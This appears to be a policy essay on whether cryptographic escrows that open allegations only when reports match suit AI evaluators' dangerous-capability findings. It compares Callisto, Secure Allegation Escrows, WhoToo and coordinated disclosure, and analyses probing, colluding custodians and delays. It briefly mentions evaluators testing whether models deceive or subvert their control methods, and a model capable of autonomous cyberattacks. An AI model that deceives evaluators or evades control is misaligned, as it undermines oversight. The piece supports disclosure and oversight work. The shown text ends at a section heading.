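A lawyer or technical expert could sort out accidental matches, as Callisto's lawyers did when they reviewed records before telling users, but no reviewer can catch a missed match, because both reports are still encrypted. This favours broad labels that leave out severity, which the report itself can describe. Evaluator A would then have to accept that a reviewer might read her report because it matched an unrelated one. If the reviewer found the two reports unrelated, the escrow could keep A's report confidential, though the reviewer would still know its contents.

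### Short menus are easy to search

To get strangers to choose the same words, the escrow would probably publish a menu. A menu of 40 model versions, 10 domains and 4 levels of severity would give 1,600 possible labels, compared with up to ten billion ten-digit phone numbers. If the key server allowed each account ten queries a day, one account could check all the labels in 160 days, or the 40 labels for a single model version in four days. Searching the phone numbers at the same speed would take more than two million years.

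Dropping severity to ease the matching problem would cut the menu to 400 labels and shorten the search for one version to a day. Stricter query limits would not help much, because honest finders also need a few queries to file under alternative labels.

A developer could exploit this if it obtained the escrow's database through a break-in or a lawsuit. It could then use an ordinary account to compute the tags for its own models and see which dangers someone had reported, though it could not read the reports. But if only two outside teams had tested an unreleased model, the tag alone would nearly identify the depositor.

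An AI escrow's lawyer could read every unmatched report if she had the database, her private key and 1,600 queries. In Callisto, she would have had to guess a name from among millions of people. The AI escrow's rule that two reports must arrive before either opens would therefore depend almost entirely on her keeping her word, or on someone blocking her queries.

Adding an obscure detail to the label, such as the exact prompt that produced a dangerous answer, would defeat the search, but it would also prevent matches, because two evaluators working separately would hardly ever use the same prompt. A good label must be something both finders can look up but outsiders cannot list.

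Some AI reports do have such an identifier. Engineers who witnessed the same incident at a lab could use the incident's internal ticket number, and a developer could assign a long random code to each unreleased version and give it only to the testers. Either would match as exactly as a phone number and would keep outsiders from searching. But the company would know every ticket number and code, so these identifiers would protect an employee least against her own employer.

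## Secure Allegation Escrows: false reports, probing and colluding custodians

An employee who deposits a report about her own employer also has to worry about who runs the escrow. Callisto relied on a single organisation and its lawyers, and a powerful company might sue, bribe or threaten them. Arun and colleagues designed Secure Allegation Escrows to resist such pressure. Their system divides every deposit among several custodians with different interests, ideally in different countries, and nobody can read a deposit early unless more than half of the custodians collude. It also ties each deposit to a real name, so that people who file false reports risk exposure.

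### Registering by name, filing without one

The custodians must be able to name a false accuser later without knowing today who filed any of the sealed reports. Arun and colleagues manage this with single-use keys, which work like tickets:

1. A user proves her identity to an authority that checks passports or staff records, then registers with every custodian under her real name.
2. Her computer generates a batch of tickets, say ten a year, and gives each custodian only a share of each ticket. Together the custodians stamp every ticket without seeing it whole. They also compute a scrambled version of it, which they store next to her name.
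3. When she has something to report, she connects through an anonymity network such as Tor and shows one ticket with its stamp. The custodians can tell that a registered user holds it, but not which one.
4. She sends the encrypted report and her chosen threshold, and gives each custodian a share of the decryption key and of the matching label.
5. Once enough matching deposits exist, a majority of custodians combine their shares and decrypt the reports. They scramble each ticket again, look up the result and find the name.

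Someone who registers just after an incident may reveal that she plans to report it. Arun and colleagues therefore want people to register before they have anything to report, such as when they join a company. The custodians also file decoy reports at random times, so a deposit made two days after an incident is weak evidence that someone has reported it. In Callisto, by contrast, whoever runs the key server can see which user is preparing a report and when.

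Callisto also had no reliable way to tie a report to its author, because the account ID in each report came from the user's own computer. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) points out that a malicious user could alter the software to file under a random ID or someone else's. One such report would be enough to open a genuine one, and the false report would carry either no name or the wrong name.

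### How buckets expose a prober

In Arun and colleagues' system, each depositor chooses her own threshold, an option that Ayres and Unkovic considered but did not favour. For example, three matching deposits with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5 all stay sealed. If a fourth person adds a matching deposit with a threshold of 3, it opens along with the deposits that have thresholds of 2 and 3, but the one with a threshold of 5 stays sealed.

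Arun and colleagues let people choose their own threshold because someone who accuses an employer may be hardly any safer with one or two fellow accusers than alone. They suggest that such a person might want a threshold of 50 or more, but few problems inside an AI lab would have 50 witnesses.

The simplest way to find groups would be to compare every deposit with every other, but then people could probe safely. A prober could file a false report with a threshold of 1,000, which would never open, and ask one corrupt custodian which deposits it matched. To prevent this, the system sorts deposits into numbered buckets according to how many more reports each is waiting for. Each bucket has its own key, and the custodians can compare two deposits only if they share a bucket. The example works like this:

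1. The first three deposits go into buckets 1, 2 and 4, because they are waiting for one, two and four more reports. The custodians cannot compare them.
2. The new deposit goes into bucket 2, where it matches the earlier deposit with a threshold of 3. Each now needs only one more report, so the pair also enters bucket 1.
3. In bucket 1 the pair matches the deposit with a threshold of 2. The three need nobody else, and they open.
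4. The deposit with a threshold of 5 is still alone in bucket 4, and the custodians cannot tell that it names the same person. One more matching deposit with a threshold of 5 or less would bring the total to five and open it.

A prober looking for a deposit that needs two more reports therefore has to file one that also needs two more. If a genuine report completes the group, his false report opens too, under his real name. The system does not let him withdraw the false report once it has matched another deposit.

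This deters only people who fear exposure, and each custodian can still see every deposit's threshold and which deposits within a bucket match. In *You Share Because We Care*, Koti, Kukkala and Patra describe attacks that use this information. They also found that the system does not check for duplicates. If a victim has set a threshold of 5, one person with ten tickets can file the other four reports himself, and the custodians learn that all four came from him only after her report has opened.

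### WhoToo: one threshold, and more work for every deposit

Dividing the work among custodians makes the system slow. Arun and colleagues tested a prototype on up to nine servers in places as far apart as Virginia, Sydney and Mumbai. Registering a ticket took tens of seconds, mostly because the servers had to wait for each other's messages, and they could process only a few reports a minute. The number of deposits already in the escrow, a simulated million in the test, did not affect the speed. Even one report a minute would be far more capacity than an escrow for AI findings needs.

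Kuykendall and colleagues designed a rival system called WhoToo, which also traces false accusers. Each report carries a group signature, which proves that a registered user signed it but hides that user's identity until enough custodians agree to trace it. WhoToo rejects a second report by the same user against the same person. It applies the same report threshold to everyone.

WhoToo's custodians count reports without reading them, by keeping an encrypted polynomial with one factor for each report. If two users accuse person 1 and one accuses person 2, the polynomial is

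F(x) = (x − 1)²(x − 2).

A factor that appears twice in a polynomial also appears in its derivative, which here is F′(x) = (x − 1)(3x − 5). When the threshold is two, the custodians therefore check whether the derivative is zero at the number assigned to the person just accused. It is zero at 1, the number of the person with two accusers, but not at 2, the number of the person with one. It is also zero at 5/3, which isn't assigned to anyone. To make such accidents extremely rare, WhoToo multiplies F by a random polynomial before taking the derivative.

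WhoToo's custodians learn only how many deposits the system holds, much less than in Arun and colleagues' design. But every report makes the polynomial longer, so each new deposit takes more computation than the last. Arun and colleagues warn that an attacker could halt WhoToo by flooding it with junk reports. Kuykendall and colleagues did not build a version whose speed they could measure. With a few dozen deposits a year and a short list of registered users, the extra computation would hardly matter, so WhoToo's secrecy would suit an AI escrow better than the speed of Arun and colleagues' design.

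Shield, a later design by Koti, Kukkala and colleagues (2023), combines personal thresholds with a check for duplicates. It hides the thresholds from the custodians and lets users change or delete their reports. Its workload also grows with the number of deposits.

### Callisto's case for a single organisation

Rajan and colleagues replied to Arun and colleagues in a later version of their own paper. They argue that people trust someone they can hold accountable, and that it is hard to say who is accountable when a group shares the work. They also expect trouble recruiting the group, since custodians need some reason to take part and whoever provides it may gain influence over them.

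They also objected to registration under a real name, because the authority that registers users learns who may be about to make a report. Callisto relied instead on invitations and on lawyers who reviewed each match. If every employee registered on their first day, the list would not reveal who might be about to report, but the employer would have to cooperate, and a lab with something to hide might refuse.

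Rajan and colleagues could also argue that Callisto had no obligations to anyone its users might report. That argument may be harder to make for an AI escrow if its donors, advisers or technical staff have ties to the labs. But Callisto's closure is a reason not to rely on one organisation, since all its deposits depended on one budget.

### Custodians who read early or refuse to open

Custodians can collude by pooling copies of their shares. Mangipudi, Lu and Kate (2021) warn in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* that colluding custodians could open selected messages before the agreed condition is met, and that nobody could detect it. Custodians can also keep a deposit sealed after its matches have arrived.

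A higher quorum makes it harder for custodians to read a deposit early but easier for them to block it. If five custodians raise their quorum from three to four, reading a deposit early takes four colluders instead of three, but blocking it permanently takes only two instead of three.

In Arun and colleagues' system, a majority of custodians can decrypt a deposit, but the matching calculations need all of them, so a single custodian can halt matching by not responding. The others can identify the unresponsive one and continue without it, but this weakens protection. If five custodians expel one, two of the remaining four could collude to read deposits, whereas before it took three.

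Mangipudi and colleagues propose deterring early reading by having each custodian deposit cryptocurrency, which they get back when the condition for opening is met. If custodians collude to decrypt a message early, at least one of them can take everyone else's deposit, so each has a reason to distrust the others. But colluders can also agree in advance to fine any member who betrays them. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies such groups and proves that no scheme can be unconditionally secure against them.

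Kelkar and colleagues' scheme offers partial protection. Custodians put down small deposits, and the scheme withstands colluders who stake up to about t times that amount on punishing a traitor among them, where t is the number of dishonest custodians needed to break it. With t = 3 and deposits of $1 million, the limit would be about $3 million. A large AI company might well pay more than that for an early look at what others know about a rival's unreleased model.

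The right penalty also depends on how long a stolen key stays useful. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) examines committees that decrypt batches of cryptocurrency transactions. If a committee keeps the same key for a long time, one secret sale lets the buyer read every later batch, so a fine that matches the profit from a single batch is too small. Arun and colleagues' system also has a long-lived key, which scrambles tickets and so connects deposits to names. If a majority of custodians reconstructed that key once, any one of them could then identify new depositors alone. The custodians could limit the damage by replacing the key every year, when users collect new tickets.

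### Depositors who file a false match

Encryption cannot stop two people from agreeing on a false story and filing it separately. The only defence is the threat that, once a match reveals their names, someone may prove they lied.

The accused can also file against himself to find out whether anyone has reported him. In an example from Kuykendall and colleagues, the threshold is three reports, and Bob suspects that somebody has accused him. He files two anonymous reports against himself. If a real report already exists, the total reaches three, and Bob finds out when the escrow contacts him as one of the accusers. If users have to register under their real names, he needs two friends to file the reports for him, and the investigation will reveal who they are.

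A company can find people to file false matching reports more easily than Bob can. Suppose an engineer deposits an allegation against her lab with a threshold of 5, so that it opens only if at least four colleagues make the same allegation. Four managers loyal to the company could each file a matching report, which would open hers even though no one else had made a sincere allegation. The managers could then say that they had shared her concern but later changed their minds, which would be hard to disprove.

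Identity checks would not help her, because the managers are real people using their real names. Arun and colleagues suggest that an employer might certify its own staff, but a lab that did this could also register people who do not exist. An outside body would have to confirm that each user is a real person who works at the lab, without telling the lab who had applied.

### When two reports share one mistake

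Honest depositors can also produce a false match if they make the same mistake. Suppose each of two reports has a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, both reports are false 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the 5% chance for one report. With ρ = 0.5 this comes to 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6%, about ten times as high.

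A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the two evaluators relied on the same source half the time, making them right or wrong together, and worked separately the other half. Raising the report threshold would then do almost nothing to prevent false releases. If a third evaluator used the same source on the same occasions, all three reports would be false 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05³ = 2.5% of the time. With independent errors, the figure would be one in 8,000.

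Two AI evaluation teams can make the same mistake for many reasons. They may use the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and if the answers were in the model's training data, both will overestimate what the model can do. They may also run the same testing software, and a bug that counts failed attacks as successes will mislead both. The escrow cannot check for this while the reports are sealed, so it counts the two reports as corroborating each other. Asking depositors to list their benchmarks and tools would at least let a reviewer discount such reports after they are released.

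Financial ties are more likely to make evaluators stay silent about the same danger than raise the same false alarm. An evaluator that takes the lab's money, or needs its permission to test the next model, has a reason to play down a dangerous result. Two evaluators with the same funder may both avoid a subject that the funder dislikes. If only three teams have tested a model and two of them depend on the lab, the third team's deposit may never have a match.

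### When the offender knows the rule

An offender who stops at one victim because accusations add up also changes how strong a report is as evidence. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who does this when the punishment is severe relative to his gain from an offence. Each potential victim decides whether to accuse him, truthfully or not, and wants to report only if she expects others to report too.

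Together these two tendencies can give a liar more confidence than an honest witness. Suppose a manager hides a safety problem in front of one of two engineers 20% of the time, choosing each equally often, and never in front of both. An engineer who saw it knows that her colleague did not. An engineer who saw nothing estimates an 11% chance that his colleague did (10 cases out of the remaining 90). If he has a grudge against the manager and is considering a false accusation, he has more reason to expect support than a real witness does.

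In Lee and Suen's model, honest accusers had more reason to expect support than false accusers did. Pei and Strulovici find that once the offender adapts, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common. In a later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, they consider courts that convict when a defendant has probably committed at least one crime. This rule lowers the largest number of crimes that anyone commits but raises the expected frequency of crime.

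They suggest lighter punishments as one remedy. In a 2018 working paper, they also suggest rewarding lone accusers, which is close to the opposite of threshold release.

If a model helps one evaluator break into a network, it will probably help the next one too, so an honest evaluator can expect others to find the same capability. But the developer decides who tests what. If it knows that a finding stays sealed until two evaluators report it, it can ask one team to test cyberattacks and another to test biology, or give them different versions of the model. Each finding would then have only one report and stay sealed, and the developer could still say that it had invited plenty of outside scrutiny.

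### Rival labs as depositors and custodians

As depositors, competing labs have the skill to find dangers in each other's models and no wish to protect a competitor, but they also have a motive to exaggerate, especially just before a rival's launch. With a threshold of two, a lab would need an accomplice to trigger the release of a false report, and faking a report is risky when others can test it.

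Mutual silence may be more likely. Every lab probably knows something unflattering about the others' models, and a lab that starts reporting can expect the others to report on it. Suppose five labs know of the same danger. If they can only report directly, the danger stays hidden only if all five stay silent, but if they all use an escrow with a threshold of two, it stays hidden even if one of them reports it.

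A lab could also probe for findings about its own model. It would file a report naming the model and a likely danger, set the threshold at two, and wait for a match. If the escrow sends matched reports to the developer so that it can fix the problem, the lab receives whatever the other depositor wrote. If the escrow sends them to a government instead, the probe reveals a real danger to officials, which may be good for the public. But the other depositor's report is then released without the second independent witness she wanted, because the matching report came from the developer.

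The threat of exposure would do little to discourage developers from probing the escrow with reports about their own models. A professor who accused himself of harassment would have to explain why, whereas a developer that reports a danger in its own model looks responsible and can say it was only asking whether anyone else had seen the same thing.

Labs that served as custodians could probe more quietly. Suppose five labs run Arun and colleagues' system, and one of them deposits a report about its own model with a threshold of 3. As a custodian, it can see whether its deposit matches another in the same bucket and when the other one arrived. If there is a match, the two reports stay sealed until a third arrives, and the lab can keep them from opening at all by refusing to take part in the calculations. The other labs would know which custodian had stopped the system, but not why.

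Custodians without models of their own would have less to gain from colluding. For a university, Kuykendall and colleagues propose that student governing boards, school services and outside advocacy groups each run a server. An AI escrow could similarly use a government testing institute, a university and a whistleblowers' charity, but they would need separate funding as well as separate servers. If each of five custodians independently has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that at least three give in is 0.9%. If a shared donor makes all five act together half the time, still with a 10% chance of giving in, that chance rises to 5.4%.

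## An evaluator's dangerous-capability finding: the cost of waiting for a second report

An evaluator who discovers that a model can break into networks needs to reach the people who can strengthen those networks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 paper that warned about finders publishing too early, proposes almost the reverse of threshold release. One report is enough to start the process. The finder sends it privately to a coordinator, which sorts incoming reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. The public hears about it later, which is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learn that the capability exists.

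### One report, then a test

The proposal borrows from software security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the maker before telling the public. Following a 2023 US executive order, it defines a dual-use capability as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The finder could be the developer's own testing team, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government institute. The defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order.

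The paper follows an invented cyber capability through the process:

1. Partway through training a model, an AI company finds that it has become much better at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help.
2. The company reports this to a coordinator in the US government.
3. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the working group on cyber threats.
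4. CISA checks the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the company tightens security around the model.
5. Government agencies and the company use the model itself to find weak points in several kinds of infrastructure, so that their owners can fix them.
6. A year later, a hostile state builds a model with similar skills and attacks, with little effect.

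An escrow that waited for a second report would probably have kept this one sealed, because only the company had access to the half-trained model. In the coordinated process, the report leads to independent confirmation in step 4, because CISA knows from it which model to test and what to look for. The paper also suggests that a government could order tests of other models of similar size, to see how far the capability has spread. An escrow gives nobody a reason to run such a test. A second evaluator has to come across the same capability in her own work, choose the same matching label and decide to deposit a report.

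The paper, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, describes many obstacles to reporting besides the legal risks. Companies feared that agencies would leak their trade secrets. Employees and contracted evaluators had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Nobody in government had the job of receiving voluntary reports, and for some dangers, such as deception by a model, no agency was clearly responsible for responding. Tests built for one company's model often did not work on another's. Evaluators and companies had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding was.

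An escrow would help with few of these. It could protect trade secrets, but so could a coordinator with good security. An agency that lacks the staff to handle one report will not do better with two at once. And if tests do not transfer between companies, a second evaluator is less likely to reproduce the first one's result.

The paper proposed building on a US reporting system that no longer exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to give the government certain test results for their most powerful models. The paper warned that the order's legal basis might not hold, because it relied on a clause of the Defense Production Act that agencies had used mainly for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which the paper said Congress should fund, became CAISI later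 that year. There still seems to be no federal coordinator like the one the paper proposed. State laws now set deadlines for reporting some incidents, and companies have made voluntary pledges. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Who could file a second report

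Outsiders can test a model before its release only with the developer's permission. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release.

Five testers may not be enough to meet a threshold of two reports, because they often divide up the work. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory experiments, and cyberattacks. A report about cyberattacks cannot match one about laboratory work, so whether the threshold can be met depends on how many teams test for the same danger.

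Developers have since started to bring evaluators into their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access. METR may therefore be the only outside team that can see a particular piece of internal evidence.

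The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for most of them:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their subject as whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.
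- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

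Apollo, METR and Transluce could conceivably come across the same case of deception, but their plans do not include searching for dangerous cyber or biological skills. If one team found such a skill before release, a second report would most likely come from a government institute or the developer itself. The British and American institutes sometimes test together, as they did with Kimi K3.

A second team also needs enough access to find what the first team found. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the new programme fell far short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least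 one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

### What the developer can hold back

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions, and did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and told readers what kinds of evidence were missing.

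OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before they become public. Transluce must show OpenAI its report in advance and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

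An evaluator who used an escrow would still be bound by contracts like these. The deposit might eventually be opened to outsiders, which would amount to publishing it, so the developer would presumably want to redact it before the evaluator encrypted it. The developer would then know about the finding from the start, and the seal would hide it only from everyone else. Heavy redaction would also make it harder for a reviewer to tell whether two matching reports described the same thing.

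One of Apollo's terms comes close to a two-source rule. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, whereas outsiders can't tell when an escrow is holding an unmatched deposit.

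### The chance of a second report

Suppose four teams test a model, and each independently has a 30% chance of finding a danger and depositing a report about it. The probability that exactly k of them do so is

C(4, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁴⁻ᵏ,

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k teams out of four. This gives:

| Number of reports | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
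|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If one report is enough, defenders hear about the danger 76% of the time. With a threshold of two, that falls to 35%, and with a threshold of three, to 8%. Only one team finds the danger in 41 of the 76 cases out of 100 where anyone does, so a threshold of two would leave more than half of the known dangers sealed. To get back to 76% with a threshold of two, each team would need a 55% chance of finding the danger and depositing a report, instead of 30%.

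Specialisation makes this worse. If only two of the four teams test cyber skills, at least one reports a cyber danger 51% of the time, but both do so only 9% of the time. Two teams that use the same methods would both report the danger more often, but their reports would corroborate each other less.

### How long the wait lasts

Now suppose many finders report the same danger at random times, on average one every two months. The average wait from the first report to the m-th is then 2(m − 1) months, or two months for a threshold of two and four months for a threshold of three. With a threshold of three, about 41% of first reports stay sealed for more than four months and 20% for more than six.

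These figures also assume that the supply of finders never runs out. Suppose there are only four teams, and each would take eight months on average to find the danger. The first report still arrives after about two months. The other three teams then take another 2.7 months on average to produce a second report, and the last two take four more months to produce a third. The average wait between the first and third reports rises from four months to 6.7.

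Four months is a long time compared with the gap between model releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* appeared in late April 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July. A system card is a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests. By 1 December, AISI had tested two further models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If an evaluator had deposited a report about GPT-5.5 in late April and the report had stayed sealed for four months, it would have opened about seven weeks after the next model's system card. By then, other finders would probably be testing the newer model and writing its name on their labels.

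Another deadline is the point when open-weight models catch up with the leading models. Transformer reported that when DeepSeek released V4 in April, the company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders. A four-month wait would use up at least two thirds of that lead, and possibly all of it.

A threshold is even harder to reach before a release. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). If the first report comes half a month before release, and further reports arrive every two months on average, the chance of a second report before release is 22%, and the chance of a third is about 3%.

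Careful assessment already takes months without escrow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR had needed to wait for a second team with comparable access to finish its own review, the warning could have come in 2027.

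A second opinion would have been useful here. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its wider study had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have read the same evidence differently, but METR didn't need to delay its warning for that team to do so.

Waiting can also catch false alarms, so the harm from delay has to be weighed against the harm from false alarms. Suppose 5% of reports are false, and waiting exposes all of them without losing any true ones. Then 19 true reports are delayed unnecessarily for every false one caught, so waiting is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than 19 times as much harm as a delay. That might be the case if a single report automatically stopped a release, but it is unlikely if the report goes to a coordinator and a false alarm only takes up a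 few specialists' time while they repeat a test.

### Reasons to keep a finding quiet

The best argument for delay is that publishing a finding can spread a dangerous method. The 2024 paper explains that defenders can get ahead of attackers only if the attackers do not yet know about a capability or have no access to a model that has it. Attackers can learn of the capability from a public report, and if the model is open-weight, they already have access. A company can usually patch a software flaw once it is reported, but nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For this reason, Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows its researchers to withhold some details indefinitely, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon.

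When several people hold the same dangerous information, the least cautious of them decides whether it comes out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Suppose four teams know a method that would do more harm than good if it became public, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If any team can publish alone, the method gets out 34% of the time. If two teams have to agree, it gets out 5% of the time. But the same threshold also impedes warnings, because a team that finds a danger can't release its warning alone.

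This is a reason to require agreement before publication, but it does not justify withholding the report from the coordinator or the developer, who can act on it without publishing it. Finders can also give a warning without revealing the method. Organisations that read about AISI's Zero Energy result could review their defences without a transcript of the attack. A workable design would therefore let defenders know at once and restrict only what goes to the public. The possible repairs to threshold release differ in how close they come to this.

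### Opening a lone report

An emergency exception that opened a lone deposit at once would rely on the depositor's own judgement of severity, which even people who can read all the evidence disagree about. METR and Anthropic both had the private version of the risk report but differed on whether the models might have crossed a warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

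A checklist could replace some of this judgement. For example, the escrow might immediately open any report of a model that completed a full simulated attack on a network. The depositor's own software could present the checklist and set the emergency flag without showing the report to anyone. This rule would have opened AISI's Zero Energy result on the first day. But it would also open many of the other findings that evaluators would think worth depositing, while a report of an unfamiliar danger missing from the checklist would stay sealed. The flag should open only the depositor's own report. If it also opened matching reports, anyone could force open other people's deposits by falsely declaring an emergency.

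A quorum of custodians, say three out of five, could be allowed to open a lone report that they consider serious, but they would have to decide before reading it, based only on a label such as "Orion 4, cyber". If they opened only a few of the reports with worrying labels, they would be guessing which ones were serious. If they opened all of them, they would be doing a coordinator's job more slowly, because three people would have to cooperate each time.

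OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce already gives one team's complete findings to a small group, the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. Unlike the custodians, the committee can read the findings before deciding what to do. But it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it does not replace a reader outside the company.

### Putting a clock on the deposit

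With a time limit, nobody has to judge severity, because every deposit opens after a fixed period whether or not a match has arrived. Transluce has a limit like this for single reports. When it finds a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, it generally tells the developer first and the public within 60 days. It may wait longer if the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem and both sides agree.

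If an escrow adopted a limit of two months, and reports arrived every two months on average as before, the waits would change as follows:

| Report threshold | Average wait without a limit | Average wait with the limit | Reports that open before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 months | 1.3 months | 63% |
| 3 | 4.0 months | 1.8 months | 26% |

With a threshold of three, about three quarters of the reports would open because time ran out before the threshold was met. A frightened employee would lose the protection she came for, since her accusation might open while she was still the only accuser. An evaluator willing to sign her findings would lose nothing, but she would have little reason to wait two months instead of reporting directly.

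Custodians could enforce the limit, but they could also break it by refusing to open the deposit. Timed-release encryption can remove that power. *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a puzzle that a computer solves by repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number each time. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the solution.

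For a small example, take 77 as the fixed number and square 2 five times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4, and the final 4 is the key. The person who sets the puzzle can take a shortcut because she made 77 by multiplying 7 and 11. From those factors she can work out that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 30 steps. Five squarings turn 2 into 2³², which therefore leaves the same remainder as 2², or 4. In a real puzzle, the fixed number has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find the factors, and solving the puzzle without them takes trillions of squarings.

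A depositor could lock her report's key in two ways, so that either a match or the solved puzzle would release it. However, it is hard to predict how long the puzzle will take, because solving it requires a fixed number of computing steps and computers get faster. Rivest set one in 1999 that he expected to take 35 years, and a programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Someone also has to keep a computer running on each deposit until it opens.

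No one can stop the puzzle or extend the deadline, either. A coordinator can give a developer two more weeks to finish a repair, but a puzzle opens the report regardless. Anyone with a copy of the deposit, including a thief, can also solve the puzzle. To keep a dangerous method from the wrong reader, the depositor could first encrypt the report so that only a coordinator can read it, and then put the encrypted report inside the puzzle. But this only delays a report that she could have sent to the coordinator on the first day.

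### Telling defenders now and the public later

The remaining fix is to notify the developer and a coordinator immediately and apply the threshold only to publication. This avoids most of the harm from waiting, because the people who can repair the model or warn likely targets no longer have to wait for a matching report. It also comes close to what Transluce already does. Transluce may also tell other companies about a security vulnerability that might affect their models, and it may give no advance notice to a developer with a record of retaliating against researchers.

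Transluce treats flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to manipulate users, differently. These flaws may have no quick technical fix, and publicising them may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much. Transluce therefore decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. A fixed report threshold would apply the same rule to a manipulative chatbot and a recipe for a pathogen.

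If publication depended on a second report, more than half of the dangers found in the example with four teams would never become public. The developer would know about them, but without a publication date it would be under less pressure to fix them. A fixed date works better, with an exception for details too dangerous to publish at all.

A second report could still be a useful sign that secrecy is failing. If two teams have found the same capability independently, attackers with access to the model can probably find it too. A coordinator could therefore plan to publish a warning after 60 days, but publish sooner if a second finder reports the same capability. In an escrow, by contrast, the finding stays secret for longer if no second report arrives. The coordinator could also recognise a match by reading both reports, even if the finders described the danger in different words.

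## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: what reporting duties leave for an escrow

A coordinator can connect two accounts of the same event only if it receives both. For several days in July 2026, two companies each had only part of the information about a breach. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, knew that an intruder had entered its systems but not who it was. OpenAI was running the intruder on its own computers and had not noticed the break-in.

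### One attack seen from two sides

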